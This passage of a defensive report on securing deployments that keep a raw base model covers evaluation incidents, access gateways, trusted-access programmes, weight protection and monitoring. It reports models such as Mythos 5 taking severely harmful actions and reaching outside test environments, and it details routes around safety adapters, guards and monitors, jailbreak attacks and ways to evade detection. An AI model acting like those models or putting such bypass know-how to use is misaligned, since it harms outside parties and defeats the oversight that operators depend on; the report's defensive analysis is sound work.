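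The evidence is strongest for Mythos 5. Researchers restarted the model at points in the original run and edited what it saw. Clearer signs that the internet was real made it more likely to acknowledge possible harm but hardly changed what it did, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. In a simulated version of the exercise, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Opus 5 and 33% for Mythos 5.1. These rates are a poor guide to ordinary use because the test was designed to provoke such behaviour, and the models took these actions only when they had correctly described some part of the situation as fake.

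These incidents are more relevant to less restricted versions of a model than to raw base models. Anthropic's runs involved about 10 to 34 hours of active work, which a raw base model probably couldn't have sustained. The faulty setup also let models reach outside systems, whereas exposing a base model to strangers requires a path inwards. But nobody had checked that the network matched its description, and the same neglect could leave an inward path open.

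### What Anthropic and AISI changed

Anthropic paused outside cyber evaluations of unreleased models and briefly paused its own. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic acknowledges that it had relied largely on one layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment. It added a classifier that looks for attempts to probe or leave that environment and for unexpected internet access. The classifier blocks any such action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic also moved its high-risk internal tests to more strongly isolated environments.

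A review of recent internal tests found several faulty configurations that models had used, though none had led to a break-in elsewhere. Anthropic is also building controls to stop employees from accidentally running agents with weaker safeguards. These controls are the most relevant of the changes to systems that keep a base model available, where an ordinary mistake could lead to the wrong model being selected.

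Outside organisations that test unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards now have to commit to a set of practices:

- The test environment has no internet access by default, and the tester verifies this before every evaluation.
- The tester first has the model try to escape, under close supervision, and confirms that the task has a legitimate solution.
- The prompt gives limits as instructions ("You should not access the internet") instead of claims about the environment, which may be false.
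- A monitor watches each run as it happens, alerts a person and ends the run if the model goes out of bounds.

Anthropic has since resumed outside evaluations under these rules and is preparing similar ones for organisations with access to Mythos 5. AISI is adding finer network controls and live monitoring, and now requires a reason for granting internet access. METR, an independent evaluation group, agreed to investigate Anthropic's incidents over an initial eight weeks, but doesn't appear to have published a report yet.

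### Comparing the failures

| Case | Where the weak point was | Control that failed | How it came to light |
|---|---|---|---|
| Storm-2139 | Customers | Keys that worked for anyone who had them | Microsoft found prohibited content made with customers' keys |
| Mythos Preview, as Bloomberg described it | A contractor | Credentials, and a location that outsiders could guess | A source spoke to Bloomberg |
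| Anthropic's evaluations | An outside testing company | Network isolation that nobody had verified | Anthropic searched old records and found the incidents up to seven months later |
| AISI's evaluation | AISI itself | Open internet access with no live monitoring of the test | Security staff noticed unusual data transfers within about three days |

Outside AISI, the weak point was always in an organisation that the model's provider had trusted with access. An operator could therefore secure its own servers and still lose control of a base model through a customer or testing partner. None of these accounts describes stolen model weights, so the provider could still cut off access once it knew about the problem.

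Incidents often went undetected for a long time. Anthropic made contact with two of the three organisations affected by the incidents it disclosed in July, and neither had noticed anything. Anthropic's first review covered 141,006 runs but missed the Opus 4.6 incident, which had happened in January. Anthropic found it in August, then widened the search to about 481 million records and found nothing else as serious.

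These cases can't show how often operators expose a raw base model by mistake. Each was discovered because it had conspicuous results, such as prohibited images or an attack on an outside company, or because an insider talked. A server that accidentally offers a base model might have no such results. Users who received rambling text would probably report it as a bug, and anyone who recognised the model and wanted to use it would have a reason to keep quiet.

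## Which access controls keep the base model out of reach?

The most important control is a gateway that every request has to pass through, on a network where nothing else can reach the model server. At the gateway, the operator fixes which model, adapter and settings a request gets, and vets anyone who needs broader access. These controls depend on the operator keeping the weights private, because someone with a copy can bypass them all.

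### Principles from shared computers

Saltzer and Schroeder (1975), in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, set out eight design principles for computers that many people share. Three of them matter most for a model server:

- **Least privilege.** *Design Principles for Security-conscious Systems*, a set of lecture slides on the 1975 paper, defines this as using "the minimal set of powers needed to get the job done". A chat app needs to request replies from the aligned model. It doesn't need to load adapters or read logits.
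- **Complete mediation.** The system checks every access. Checking a user at login isn't enough if a later request can switch models.
- **Fail-safe defaults.** Saltzer and Schroeder's rule is to "base access decisions on permission rather than exclusion". An operator who lists the permitted models is safer than one who bans the base model by name, because a colleague may later give the base model a second name.

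In computer security, a checkpoint that enforces such rules is called a *reference monitor*. It has to run on every access, resist tampering and be small enough to test thoroughly. A guard model can't meet the last condition, since nobody can test a neural network on every possible input. The rule about which models a user may call should therefore be written in a few lines of ordinary code, even if a guard model also screens the requests.

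Saltzer and Schroeder also explain that unwanted access paths go unnoticed for so long because normal use doesn't include attempts to exploit them. They recommend asking who can access a file, then who can change those permissions, and then who can change the rules for changing them. On a model server, a user who can't call the base model but can unload the safety adapter has access to the base model in practice.

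### One deployment, path by path

Suppose a company uses vLLM to serve a raw 70-billion-parameter base model, and one adapter supplies all the instruction-following and refusals. Customers use it through a chat app. There are at least seven paths to the base model:

| Path | Control | Cost | What stays open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naming the base model in a request | A gateway with a list of permitted models | One more component to run | Any route around the gateway |
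| Loading, replacing or removing an adapter | No loading at runtime; the server accepts only signed adapters | A restart for each update | A signed adapter that refuses poorly |
| Lowering the adapter's scale, which acts as the mixing weight | A fixed value on the server; the gateway deletes the field from requests | No adjustment for individual customers | Staff who can edit the configuration |
| Reading token probabilities | None returned, or only a few from the final output | Developers lose a measure of the model's confidence | Estimates from repeated sampling |
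| Batch jobs | The jobs call the gateway with their own credentials | Slower jobs | Scripts that load their own copy of the model |
| Test endpoints | A separate network, and keys that expire | Duplicate equipment | Testers and contractors with valid access |
| Stored weights | Encryption, few authorised accounts and limits on outgoing data | Slower repairs and recovery | Administrators of the running server |

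The gateway has to read the contents of each request as well as its destination. vLLM's *Security* recommends a proxy that passes requests only to listed endpoints, but the model's name is inside the request, so calls for the base model and the adapter go to the same permitted endpoint. The safest gateway replaces the name the user sent with the adapter's name. It also shouldn't allow everything under vLLM's main address prefix, because the endpoints that load and remove adapters share that prefix.

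A gateway does little to protect the base model if people can reach the server without going through it. Some vLLM endpoints work without an API key. One of them runs the model just as the protected endpoints do, and another can update the model's weights. An optional second interface has no authentication or encryption. When several machines share one large model, they exchange data unencrypted and accept connections from anywhere. The operator should therefore use a firewall that lets only the gateway reach the server, and keep traffic between the model's machines on an isolated network.

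A gateway can also expose the base model through its default behavior. *Enable secure LLM inferencing over protected enterprise content with access-controlled LoRA adapters*, by Venkatesh, Penumalla and colleagues, describes an IBM demonstration in which a gateway checks a user's signed identity token, looks up the user's role and selects an adapter that the role permits. If a storage expert asks about mainframes, a subject outside that role, the gateway sends the request to the model without an adapter. This is harmless in the demonstration because the underlying model follows instructions and the adapters hold only technical knowledge. If the underlying model were a raw base model, the same rule would give users access to it when they lacked permission for the adapter.

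A *digital signature* on an adapter lets the server confirm that an approved person released the file and that nobody has changed it since. It doesn't show that the adapter refuses anything. An attacker might reinstall an old, weaker adapter whose signature is still valid, so the server should reject versions below a set minimum. Server extensions need the same care. vLLM loads an endpoint extension only if the operator names it, but once loaded, the extension can silently override a built-in endpoint.

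Operators most easily overlook access through batch jobs and test endpoints, because customers never see them. A nightly script that starts its own copy of the model bypasses the gateway and its access controls. vLLM also has a development mode that lets callers run arbitrary internal commands on the server, and its documentation warns operators never to use it in production. If test and production systems use different credentials, a key leaked from a test won't give access to the live service.

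### How much can token probabilities give away?

Blocking λ = 0 doesn't hide the base model's token probabilities in a system that blends logits. Each token's logit changes linearly with λ, so anyone who can read the full blended probabilities at two other values of λ can calculate the base model's. Logits don't change this simply with an adapter's scale, but an operator should still avoid offering full probabilities together with an adjustable scale.

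If the server returns probabilities for only the five most likely tokens, a user learns much less, and developers can still see how confident the model was. Returning none is safer, though a user can still estimate probabilities by sampling many replies to the same prompt. Measuring a 50% probability to within three percentage points takes about 1,000 samples, in which a token with a probability of 0.1% would appear about once.

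Repeated sampling is also a risk in itself. By default, vLLM lets a user request up to 16,384 replies at once. If a model complies with a harmful request 0.1% of the time, that many replies would include about 16 harmful answers. vLLM's suggested limit for public servers is 64 or 128, mainly to save memory. At 64 replies, the chance of at least one harmful answer is about 6%. A user could send the request again, so the gateway also has to count tries across requests.

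### When the safety component times out

Suppose the server in the example restarts and has to fetch its safety adapter, but the storage system doesn't respond within 30 seconds. If the server fails open, it answers with the base model. If it fails closed, it reports itself as unavailable, and the gateway sends requests to other servers or returns an error.

If the whole service receives a million requests a day, an hour-long outage affects about 42,000 of them. If 100 requests per million are harmful, failing open would let about four harmful requests reach the base model, while failing closed would turn away about 42,000 harmless ones. An operator comparing only these numbers might prefer to fail open.

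The comparison omits that a raw base model handles ordinary requests badly. Judging by the bare Llama 2's results, most of the 42,000 users would get useless text if the guard failed open, so failing closed would deny them little. The choice is harder when the guard that times out is protecting a less restricted model that still answers ordinary questions well.

The average of four harmful requests also depends on outages happening at random. An attacker who finds that very long or numerous requests make the guard time out can cause an outage whenever they want. Failing closed stops that attack, but it lets the attacker shut down the service for everyone else. Saltzer and Schroeder count this *denial of use* as a security violation in its own right.

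Operators can make failing closed less disruptive by keeping a copy of the adapter on each server or running a spare guard. During an outage, they can also send requests to a weaker aligned model, as Anthropic does with flagged requests. The fallback has to be a model the operator would offer without the guard.

### How do trusted-access programmes decide whom to let in?

Some people have a good reason to use a model with fewer refusals. The largest documented programmes that give them access are for cybersecurity, and they lift safeguards on trained assistants. An operator who gives researchers a base model could use most of the same controls.

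Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) has three tiers:

| Tier | Work it covers | Who can apply | User limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Malware analysis, incident response and confirming vulnerabilities | Organisations and individuals | None by default |
| Red Team Access | Authorised break-in tests and exploit development | Organisations | 75 |
| Specialized Access | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids | Organisations, which Anthropic reviews with the US government | 25 |

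Individuals show a government identity document and may have to take a live selfie. A testing firm applying for Red Team Access needs evidence of its work, such as an accreditation or public credit for discovering a flaw. It must also attest that it runs background checks, controls its staff's devices and restricts outgoing network traffic. An attestation is weaker than an inspection because it relies on the applicant to describe its own security accurately.

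Every tier changes only the cybersecurity safeguards. The biology safeguards stay on, and Anthropic bans some activities in all tiers, including denial-of-service attacks and mass destruction of data. It also requires customers to let it retain their data to look for misuse, though some are exempt. InfoQ's *Anthropic Releases and Temporarily Suspends Claude Fable 5* reports that Microsoft removed Fable 5 from its internal Copilot because the 30-day retention rule conflicted with Microsoft's own policy.

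OpenAI runs a similar programme called Daybreak, with a Blue tier for defensive work and a Red tier for advanced testing. After approval, an administrator still has to turn access on for particular users or projects, and in the Codex app the setting that reduces refusals is off by default. For GPT-6.1 Terra, a request that omits the setting gets the standard safeguards. The same default would also suit λ or an adapter's scale.

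Users need separate approval for GPT-6 Cyber, OpenAI's most restricted cyber model, which accepts API requests only from internet addresses on an approved list. Someone with a stolen API key would also have to send requests from one of those addresses, which would have made the stolen keys in the Storm-2139 case harder to resell. OpenAI says individuals in the Blue tier need a physical security key and can lose access if they remove it from their account.

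Anthropic is reducing its reliance on stored keys. Defense Access currently allows only keys that expire within seven days, and from December 15, 2026 it won't allow long-lived keys at all. Customers can instead have a program prove its identity through their own login system and receive a token that expires in minutes, as Anthropic's *Workload Identity Federation* describes. A stolen token soon becomes useless, but an intruder who controls the program can keep requesting new ones.

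These controls can also interrupt legitimate work. If a customer exceeds the user limit for Red Team or Specialized Access in Anthropic's developer console, all its workspaces lose access until the customer is back within the limit. Administrators count towards the total, so promoting an unrelated employee to administrator could cut off a testing team that is already at the limit. OpenAI found a fault in its verification process, removed access from the affected Blue users and told them to reapply.

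### Contractors and resellers

Each contractor or reseller adds an organisation whose mistakes can expose the model. Anthropic now tells companies that use outside testers to have the testing firm apply for its own access. This would make it clearer who is responsible in a case like that of Mythos Preview, where a contractor's credentials reportedly let outsiders in. It wouldn't stop a contractor's employee from sharing a login.

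An October version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) lists reasons for refusing an organisation, including the risk that someone could divert the model's capabilities or legally compel the organisation to give access. Anthropic is also more cautious with organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or law enforcement customers.

Cloud resellers can weaken oversight if they don't support all of the developer's controls. Amazon Bedrock, which resells access to many companies' models, doesn't yet let Anthropic's staff review automated safety flags. Anthropic therefore limits the programme on Bedrock to organisations that already have an exemption from data retention. TechRound reports that when OpenAI released an earlier cyber model, it warned that there might be limits on platforms where it has less visibility into users.

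A customer may also want to use the model to serve its own clients. Anthropic approves services in which the customer's staff run the model and give clients only the finished work. It also accepts applications for defensive products whose users can't direct the model or see its raw output, but not yet for products that let users write their own prompts. OpenAI forbids Daybreak customers from reselling access or building it into products for others.

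Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) describes a similar use of least privilege. In Claude Security, Mythos 5 scans a customer's code in the background and returns a list of flaws with suggested fixes. The customer can't ask it for an exploit, which reduces the risk considerably, although a description of a flaw could still help someone who had submitted another organisation's code. The same approach suits a base model when researchers need only a score or a statistic, which the server can compute while keeping the text private.

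### The June 2026 suspension

On June 12, 2026, three days after the release of Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the US government ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using them. The order covered people inside and outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent the order.

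Because the order took effect immediately and Anthropic had "no reliable way to verify nationality in real-time", it cut off every user of both models, including Americans. Its other models, such as Opus 4.8, stayed available.

The government's letter gave no details of its concern. Anthropic understood that the government acted because the Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable's safeguards. It objected that applying the same standard generally, and recalling any model over one narrow bypass, would halt almost all new releases. Engadget's *Anthropic gets US government's permission to redeploy its Mythos cybersecurity AI model* relays reports of a second concern, that a group linked to China had gained access to Mythos 5.

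The shutdown didn't affect every related model. Constantin (2026), in *Early users of Anthropic's Mythos still have access after US order*, reports that some early testers of Mythos Preview kept their access, including Cisco and the industrial security company Dragos, while the EU's cybersecurity agency was left without access. Techzine adds that the order didn't explicitly mention Mythos Preview, so participants were unsure whether the order covered it.

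On June 26, the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a group of US organisations, but Fable 5 remained unavailable. The Business Times' *US allows Anthropic to release Mythos AI to 'trusted' US organizations* (2026) put the number of organisations at more than 100, and Fortune (2026) reported that about 200 firms had used Mythos through Project Glasswing earlier that month. The government lifted the controls on both models on June 30, after Anthropic had trained the classifier that blocks the Amazon technique, and Fable 5 returned worldwide on July 1.

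### What the suspension implies for identity checks

An operator can separate users only by facts it has already collected and checked. Anthropic had accounts for its users but no reliable record of their nationalities, which it couldn't have determined from billing or internet addresses. In effect, its identity check failed closed, denying access to anyone whose nationality it couldn't verify. This was the only sure way to comply with the order immediately, but it also cut off many people the order didn't cover.

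Checking every account holder's passport in advance would have solved only part of the problem, because one business account can serve thousands of people. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's analysis, *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, warned customers that foreign employees and contractors might still reach the models through internal tools or automated agents. It told companies to look for model aliases, fallback rules and outside suppliers that might still send requests to a suspended model. The same search would find forgotten routes to a base model.

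Adding more identity checks has drawbacks. Anthropic has a contractor, Persona, collect and hold users' identity documents and selfies, so one more company has sensitive data to protect. Nationality is also a poor guide to whether someone intends harm. Checking each person before granting access is practical for a base model that only a few researchers need, but for a public product with hundreds of millions of users it would be slow and intrusive, and would exclude people without suitable documents.

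An easier preparation is to give each group of users separate credentials, so the operator can cut off one group without the others. Saltzer and Schroeder noted that withdrawing access immediately can severely disrupt users, while letting them finish may leave sensitive information exposed. An operator should decide beforehand which groups it can suspend at once and test that the cutoff works on every copy of the model.

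### Protecting the weights

The stored weights need stronger protection than the chat service. Encrypting the files prevents someone who copies a disk from using them. But the server has to decrypt the weights to run the model, and an intruder who controls the server may then read them from memory. Some processors can keep memory encrypted and release the key only to approved software, which reduces this risk but makes the system somewhat slower and less convenient to run.

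The software around the weights needs the same protection. vLLM is designed for private cache folders and loads files from them without checking for tampering. Loading some of the file formats can run code, so anyone who can write to those folders might be able to take over the program that holds the decrypted weights. Only the server should use the account that writes to the cache.

Limiting outgoing data can slow the theft of a model, because its weights are far larger than the text it produces. At two bytes per weight, a 70-billion-parameter model takes up 140 gigabytes, while a thousand people receiving 50 tokens a second need only about 0.2 megabytes a second in total. Capping outgoing traffic at 1 megabyte a second would not affect these users, but copying the model would take about 39 hours. A thief could compress the weights to a quarter of that size, at some loss of quality, and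 finish in about ten hours, so the cap works only if someone notices the unusual traffic in time. The cap also slows legitimate transfers, so staff need an approved way to move the weights, ideally one that takes two people to authorise.

None of these measures helps once the weights are on a user's machine, because the user controls any gateway or signature check that runs there. In 1975, Saltzer and Schroeder called attempts to control information after its release "strings" and found that computer systems with them were rare and incomplete. A licence can still forbid removing the adapter, but the operator can no longer suspend access as Anthropic did in June.

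## Can monitoring show that the base model is answering?

Monitoring can reliably show that the base model is answering if the system records which components produced each reply. It is much harder to tell from the reply alone, because an aligned model often writes what its base model would have written, and either one can produce a harmful reply. Detecting that a reply resembles the base model's behaviour requires statistics and produces false alarms.

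### Logging the components

For each request, a useful log records:

- the exact model that ran, identified by a cryptographic hash of its weights
- the adapter, also identified by its hash, and its scale
- the mixing weight λ, or the share of tokens that a router gave to each model
- the guard's score and decision, including any timeout
- the account and the route by which the request arrived

The server that runs the model has to record whether the safety adapter was applied, because a gateway can log only what was requested. If adapter support is off and the server ignores the request for the adapter, the gateway's log will list the adapter even though the base model answered.

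Comparing the two logs can also expose a hidden route to the model. If the gateway forwarded 1,000,000 requests in a day and the model server handled 1,000,050, 50 requests bypassed the gateway, perhaps from a forgotten batch script or an intruder. An intruder who controls the server can falsify its log, so the server should send each entry immediately to a separate machine that accepts new entries but doesn't allow changes to old ones.

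### Test requests that the system should always refuse

A log can't show whether a correctly loaded adapter refuses harmful requests, so the operator can send some as tests on a schedule and raise an alarm if the system answers one.

One harmful test request isn't enough to detect that the base model is answering, because the base model may refuse it too. If it refuses 48% of harmful requests, as Llama 3 8B did on one test set in *SafeEvo*, a single request would miss the failure 48% of the time. Five different requests would all miss it about 2.5% of the time, if the results are independent.

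Partial failures take more tests to find. If one of 50 servers has lost its adapter and the gateway spreads requests evenly, each test has about a 1% chance of reaching that server and getting an answer. The operator would need 287 tests for a 95% chance of noticing the fault, or almost five hours of testing at one a minute. Testing every server once a minute would probably reveal it within five minutes.

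Small changes in a blend are also hard to detect. In the worked example for blending, lowering λ from 1 to 0.5 raises compliance to 8.7%, and the operator would have a 95% chance of detecting the change with 33 tests. At λ = 0.75, compliance is 1%, and the operator would need about 300 tests for the same chance.

If a guard blocks a test request, the operator learns nothing about the model behind it. The operator therefore also needs tests that bypass the guard, and the route they use needs access controls because it is another path to the model. A few simple questions with known answers would usually expose a raw base model without making the system write anything dangerous, but they wouldn't expose a less restricted version, which answers ordinary questions normally.

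### Alerts on configuration changes

The third tool compares the running configuration with an approved copy and alerts someone when they differ. It should cover λ, adapter hashes and scales, the guard's threshold, the list of permitted models and the firewall rules. These alerts can arrive before any user gets a bad reply. But they don't help when a component breaks while its settings stay the same, or when the approved settings were wrong from the start.

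| Failure | Component logs | Test requests | Configuration alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| The safety adapter doesn't load and the server answers anyway | Yes | Usually | No |
| Someone lowers λ | Yes | Only with enough tests | Yes |
| The guard times out and fails open | Yes | Only if a test arrives during the outage | No |
| An approved adapter refuses poorly | No | Yes | No |
| Someone reaches the server without using the gateway | Only by comparing two logs | No | Only if a setting changed to allow it |
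| A thief uses a vetted customer's key | The entries look normal | No | No |
| Someone copies the weights and runs them elsewhere | No | No | No |

The last two rows need other evidence, such as unusual behaviour by an account or unusual outgoing traffic.

### Measuring resemblance with the log-ratio

If the logs are missing or unreliable, an operator can ask which model was more likely to write a given reply. The *log-ratio* compares the probabilities that the two models give to a token y after the text x:

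log[π_aligned(y|x) / π_base(y|x)]

A positive value means the aligned model was more likely to write the token, and a negative value means the base model was. Adding the values for every token gives the log-ratio of the whole reply, which also serves as a measure of reward in blending and proxy tuning.

Take the two models from the blending example, which can open a reply to a harmful request only by complying or refusing:

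| First token | Base model | Aligned model | Log-ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complies | 0.90 | 0.001 | −6.80 |
| Refuses | 0.10 | 0.999 | +2.30 |

When the aligned model generates the first token, the log-ratio averages 0.999 × 2.30 + 0.001 × (−6.80), or about 2.29, which is the KL divergence of the aligned model from the base model. When the base model generates it, the average is 0.90 × (−6.80) + 0.10 × 2.30, or about −5.89. The first token is therefore strong evidence of which model generated it.

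Later tokens usually give much less evidence. If the models agree on the other 199 tokens of a 200-token reply, those tokens have log-ratios near zero, and the average for the whole reply is only −0.034. A monitor that averages over the reply will obscure the evidence from the one token on which the models disagree.

The log-ratio also doesn't measure harm. A base model's harmless rambling would get a negative score, while a harmful reply that an aligned model wrote after a successful jailbreak could get a positive one.

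### Tracing unsafe replies to an earlier model

In *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains*, Pathmanathan and Huang (2026) tested whether a model's unsafe replies resemble those of the model it was trained from. They used *deliberative alignment*, which trains a model to reason about safety rules before it answers. Six smaller chat models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families learned from example reasoning written by seven reasoning models with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters. The "base" in these experiments is the chat model before this safety training, so it already followed instructions and had some alignment.

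When a trained model gave an unsafe reply, it often gave safe ones on other tries. Pathmanathan and Huang therefore sampled eight replies to each request and looked for a signal that would pick out a safe one. They found that the KL divergence between the trained model and its earlier version was lower on average for unsafe replies, so safety training had changed the model less on those replies.

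A stronger signal was *latent similarity*. Each model reads the request and the reply, and the system records that model's internal activity at the last token as a vector. It then computes the cosine similarity between the two vectors, which is 1 when they point in the same direction. Unsafe replies tended to have higher similarity, so the system chose the reply with the lowest similarity.

The table shows how much each signal reduced attack success compared with taking a single reply. A negative figure means attacks succeeded more often. DAN is a collection of jailbreaks that people have used in practice.

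| Models compared | Signal | DAN | WildJailbreak | StrongREJECT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After safety training, against the earlier chat model | KL divergence | 19.1% | 17.0% | 31.9% |
| The same | Latent similarity | 28.2% | 31.3% | 35.4% |
| After further reinforcement learning, against the earlier chat model | KL divergence | −14.2% | −11.4% | 24.8% |
| The same | Latent similarity | 21.9% | 35.3% | 48.0% |
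| Ordinary chat model, against its raw base model | KL divergence | −1.0% | 0.0% | −2.0% |
| The same | Latent similarity | 0.8% | −0.5% | 2.3% |

Latent similarity worked in the first two settings. Choosing among the eight replies at random made almost no difference, so the gain didn't come just from sampling more replies. These figures use layer 12 of every model. Choosing the best layer for each model and test gave reductions of 42% to 56% after safety training, but that requires already knowing the results.

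The last two rows are the closest to a system that keeps a raw base model, and the signal was nearly useless there. Using the signal with one model, Qwen2.5 1.5B, raised attack success on StrongREJECT from 25.8% to 34.1%. Pathmanathan and Huang suggest that the effect may be a by-product of teaching a model to reason.

Even in the settings where the average was good, results also varied widely between models. With the signal, attack success on StrongREJECT fell from 11.8% to 1.5% for one 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, but rose from 22.6% to 31.9% for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model that had learned from a different teacher. Against an attacker who revised each request over several turns, attack success fell only from 68% to 66% on one model and stayed at 18% on another.

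Choosing replies this way also made the models less useful. The safety-trained models' accuracy fell by 7.6% on school mathematics and 11.4% on a test of general knowledge, compared with using a single reply.

Even the good results don't show that latent similarity would work as an alarm. The system only had to rank eight replies to the same request, whereas a monitor has to judge a single reply, using a threshold that works for every kind of request. Pathmanathan and Huang don't report a detection rate or a false-alarm rate.

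### Tokens that the base model still favours

In *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning*, Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) call a token *base-favoured* if the base model gives it a higher probability than the aligned model does, which makes the log-ratio of aligned to base probability negative. They argue that training changes the start of a reply more than the rest, so later tokens keep more of the base model's preferences.

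In the first few positions of a reply, the count of base-favoured tokens was about 45 for harmful requests and 30 for harmless ones. From around the fifteenth position on, the counts were 35 and 25. Most of these tokens were punctuation, formatting and common words, so a list of them wouldn't alarm a reviewer.

There are other reasons to doubt the count as an alarm. Each model's probabilities add up to 1, so any two models that differ must have some base-favoured tokens. The count was also highest at the start of the reply, where the two models differ most, so a high count doesn't mean that the aligned model is behaving like the base model. The comparison paired the Llama 3.1 base model with the Llama 3 chat model, so part of the difference may come from the change of version. The harmful requests came with openings written to get past refusals, which may also have affected the counts.

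The evidence for using these tokens as a defence is better. Bach and colleagues lowered the aligned model's logit for each base-favoured token in proportion to the gap between the two models. For those tokens, this is the same as blending with λ above 1. On Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, the defence cut the success rate of attacks that supply the first four tokens of the reply from 47.5% to 0.2%. Most scores on other tests moved by less than two points, though the score on ToxiGen fell from 53.3% to 48.6%.

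They also trained models to suppress the tokens permanently. This reduced the success rate of attacks with longer supplied openings from 90.1% to 14.8% on Llama 3.1 8B and from 85.9% to 44.3% on Qwen2.5 7B. The trained models don't need the base model at runtime.

### Monitoring can be a reason to keep the base model

A defender can't compute any of these signals without the base model. In a blend this adds almost no computation, because the system already calculates both models' logits. If a system otherwise runs only an aligned model, the operator would have to bring the base model back to check for its influence. Bach and colleagues note that running both models and making the additional calculations limits practical use.

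An operator who wants the signal can reduce the risk by scoring saved replies on an isolated machine. The base model there only has to read text, and the machine can return a single number to the monitoring team. Scoring only a sample of replies would take less computation but would miss most rare events. Component logs are the better place to start because they don't need the base model.

### Why most alerts are false

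Monitors have the same problem with rare events as guards do. If 100 requests in every million are harmful, a monitor that detects 95% of them and wrongly flags 1% of the rest produces 95 true alerts and about 10,000 false ones, so about one alert in 106 is real. At two minutes per alert, reviewing them all would take about 336 hours.

Catching more cases would hardly help, because a monitor that missed none but had the same false-alarm rate would add only five true alerts. Running a second check on the alerts, with the same error rates, would help far more, leaving 90 true alerts and 100 false ones, but only if the two checks make unrelated mistakes.

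Grouping alerts by server or account also makes them more useful. If a server loses its safety adapter, the base model writes all of its replies. A signal that flags 95% of base-model replies and 1% of others would then flag about 95 of that server's next 100 replies, instead of the usual one. Resemblance signals may therefore be accurate enough to detect a broken server even when they are too inaccurate to classify a single reply.

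The same reasoning applies to an attacker. An account that sends 100 harmful requests would trigger about 95 alerts, compared with an average of one for 100 harmless requests. In practice, false alarms cluster in certain accounts, because a security researcher or a biologist may trigger them all day. An account's history still gives a reviewer much more evidence than a single request does, but someone has to keep that history.

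### What 30 days of traffic can reveal

Anthropic's 30-day retention rule for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 mainly affected businesses with *zero data retention*, an arrangement where the provider doesn't keep their prompts or replies. Anthropic already kept consumers' conversations for safety purposes.

Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Mythos-class models* gives *best-of-N jailbreaking* as one reason. In this attack, someone sends hundreds of slight variations of a request, hoping that one works. Each variation may look unremarkable, but the series is easy to recognise. Espionage and extortion campaigns can also be hard to detect from single requests. *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes an operation against roughly 50 organisations in which an AI agent gave attack tasks to other agents and kept stolen credentials between sessions.

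Retained traffic can also reveal that a key has been stolen, because the thief is likely to use the account differently from its owner. According to Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* (2026), such thefts are hard to detect without monitoring traffic for abnormal behaviour. For a system that keeps a base model, the same records could reveal someone sampling one prompt thousands of times to estimate its token probabilities. They would also show the operator who received replies during an outage.

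An attacker can avoid some of this by working slowly or spreading requests over many accounts. The 30-day limit also matters when an operator discovers a failure late. Anthropic found some incidents from its own testing up to seven months after they happened, and ordinary customer traffic of that age would already be gone.

### The privacy cost

The retained data can include trade secrets, medical details and legal advice, and storing it gives intruders something new to steal. To limit that risk, Anthropic lets its employees read a conversation only if a system flags it for potential serious harm or the customer asks in writing. A small group of approved reviewers uses software that prevents copying, and a tamper-proof log records every access. Anthropic deletes the data after 30 days unless a safety investigation or the law requires keeping it longer. Anthropic also says it won't train new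 Claude models on the data.

CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* reports that privacy rules had kept banks, healthcare providers and law firms from adopting the models. In September, Anthropic offered eligible customers temporary zero retention while it prepared a replacement. The headline overstates the change, since Anthropic's *Covered Models* still lists a default minimum retention of 30 days for every version up to 5.2. The classifiers that screen incoming requests stay on whether or not data is retained.

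The replacement, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, entered public beta in November. Customers keep the conversations in their own cloud storage, encrypted with their own keys. Automated systems search the conversations for patterns across requests. When they find one, they create a report, without prompts or replies, for the customer's security team. Pogorelec adds that staff at Anthropic and the cloud providers can't read the conversations. OpenAI has tested a similar system, which sends the company only a narrow safety signal, according to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026).

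This protects privacy better, but it leaves the customer to read the conversations and decide which alerts are real. That works well if the customer's key was stolen, but badly if the customer is misusing the model.

Component logs avoid most of this conflict. A record of the model, adapter, mixing weight and guard decision doesn't need to include the prompt or the reply, so an operator can keep it for a year or more with little harm to privacy. The record can show that a base model answered requests from a particular account eight months ago, but it won't reveal a slow attack through the aligned model.

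## When can the base model be removed or made less dangerous?

An operator can remove the base model once the system no longer needs to vary how much it relies on that model. To do this, the operator can train a single model to behave like the base and aligned models together, or merge the safety training into the base weights. Removal is harder when the base model supplies variety that aligned models lack. Removing the base model also leaves hazardous knowledge in the aligned model. Developers can keep much of that knowledge out by changing the pretraining data, but only when they train a new model.

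### Training one model to imitate a blend

*Flexible Realignment of Language Models* includes a method for turning a λ blend into an ordinary model. The operator picks λ and trains a copy of the reference model, called the *student*, to match the blend's next-token probabilities. At each position in the training text, the loss is

KL(student ‖ softmax[λ · aligned logits + (1−λ) · reference logits])

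The loss is zero when the student's outputs match the blend's. Training needs both original models because they compute the target, but the finished student runs alone and uses only the resources of one model.

The main experiment was about the length of a model's reasoning. The reference was a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model from DeepSeek. The aligned model was DeepScaleR, a version of the same model with further training on mathematics, which made it more accurate and briefer. Each student trained for 200 steps, with 16 examples per step. AIME is a mathematics competition, and MATH-500 is a set of competition-style problems.

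| Model | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | MATH-500 | Tokens saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 30.0% | 19.6% | 80.2% | – |
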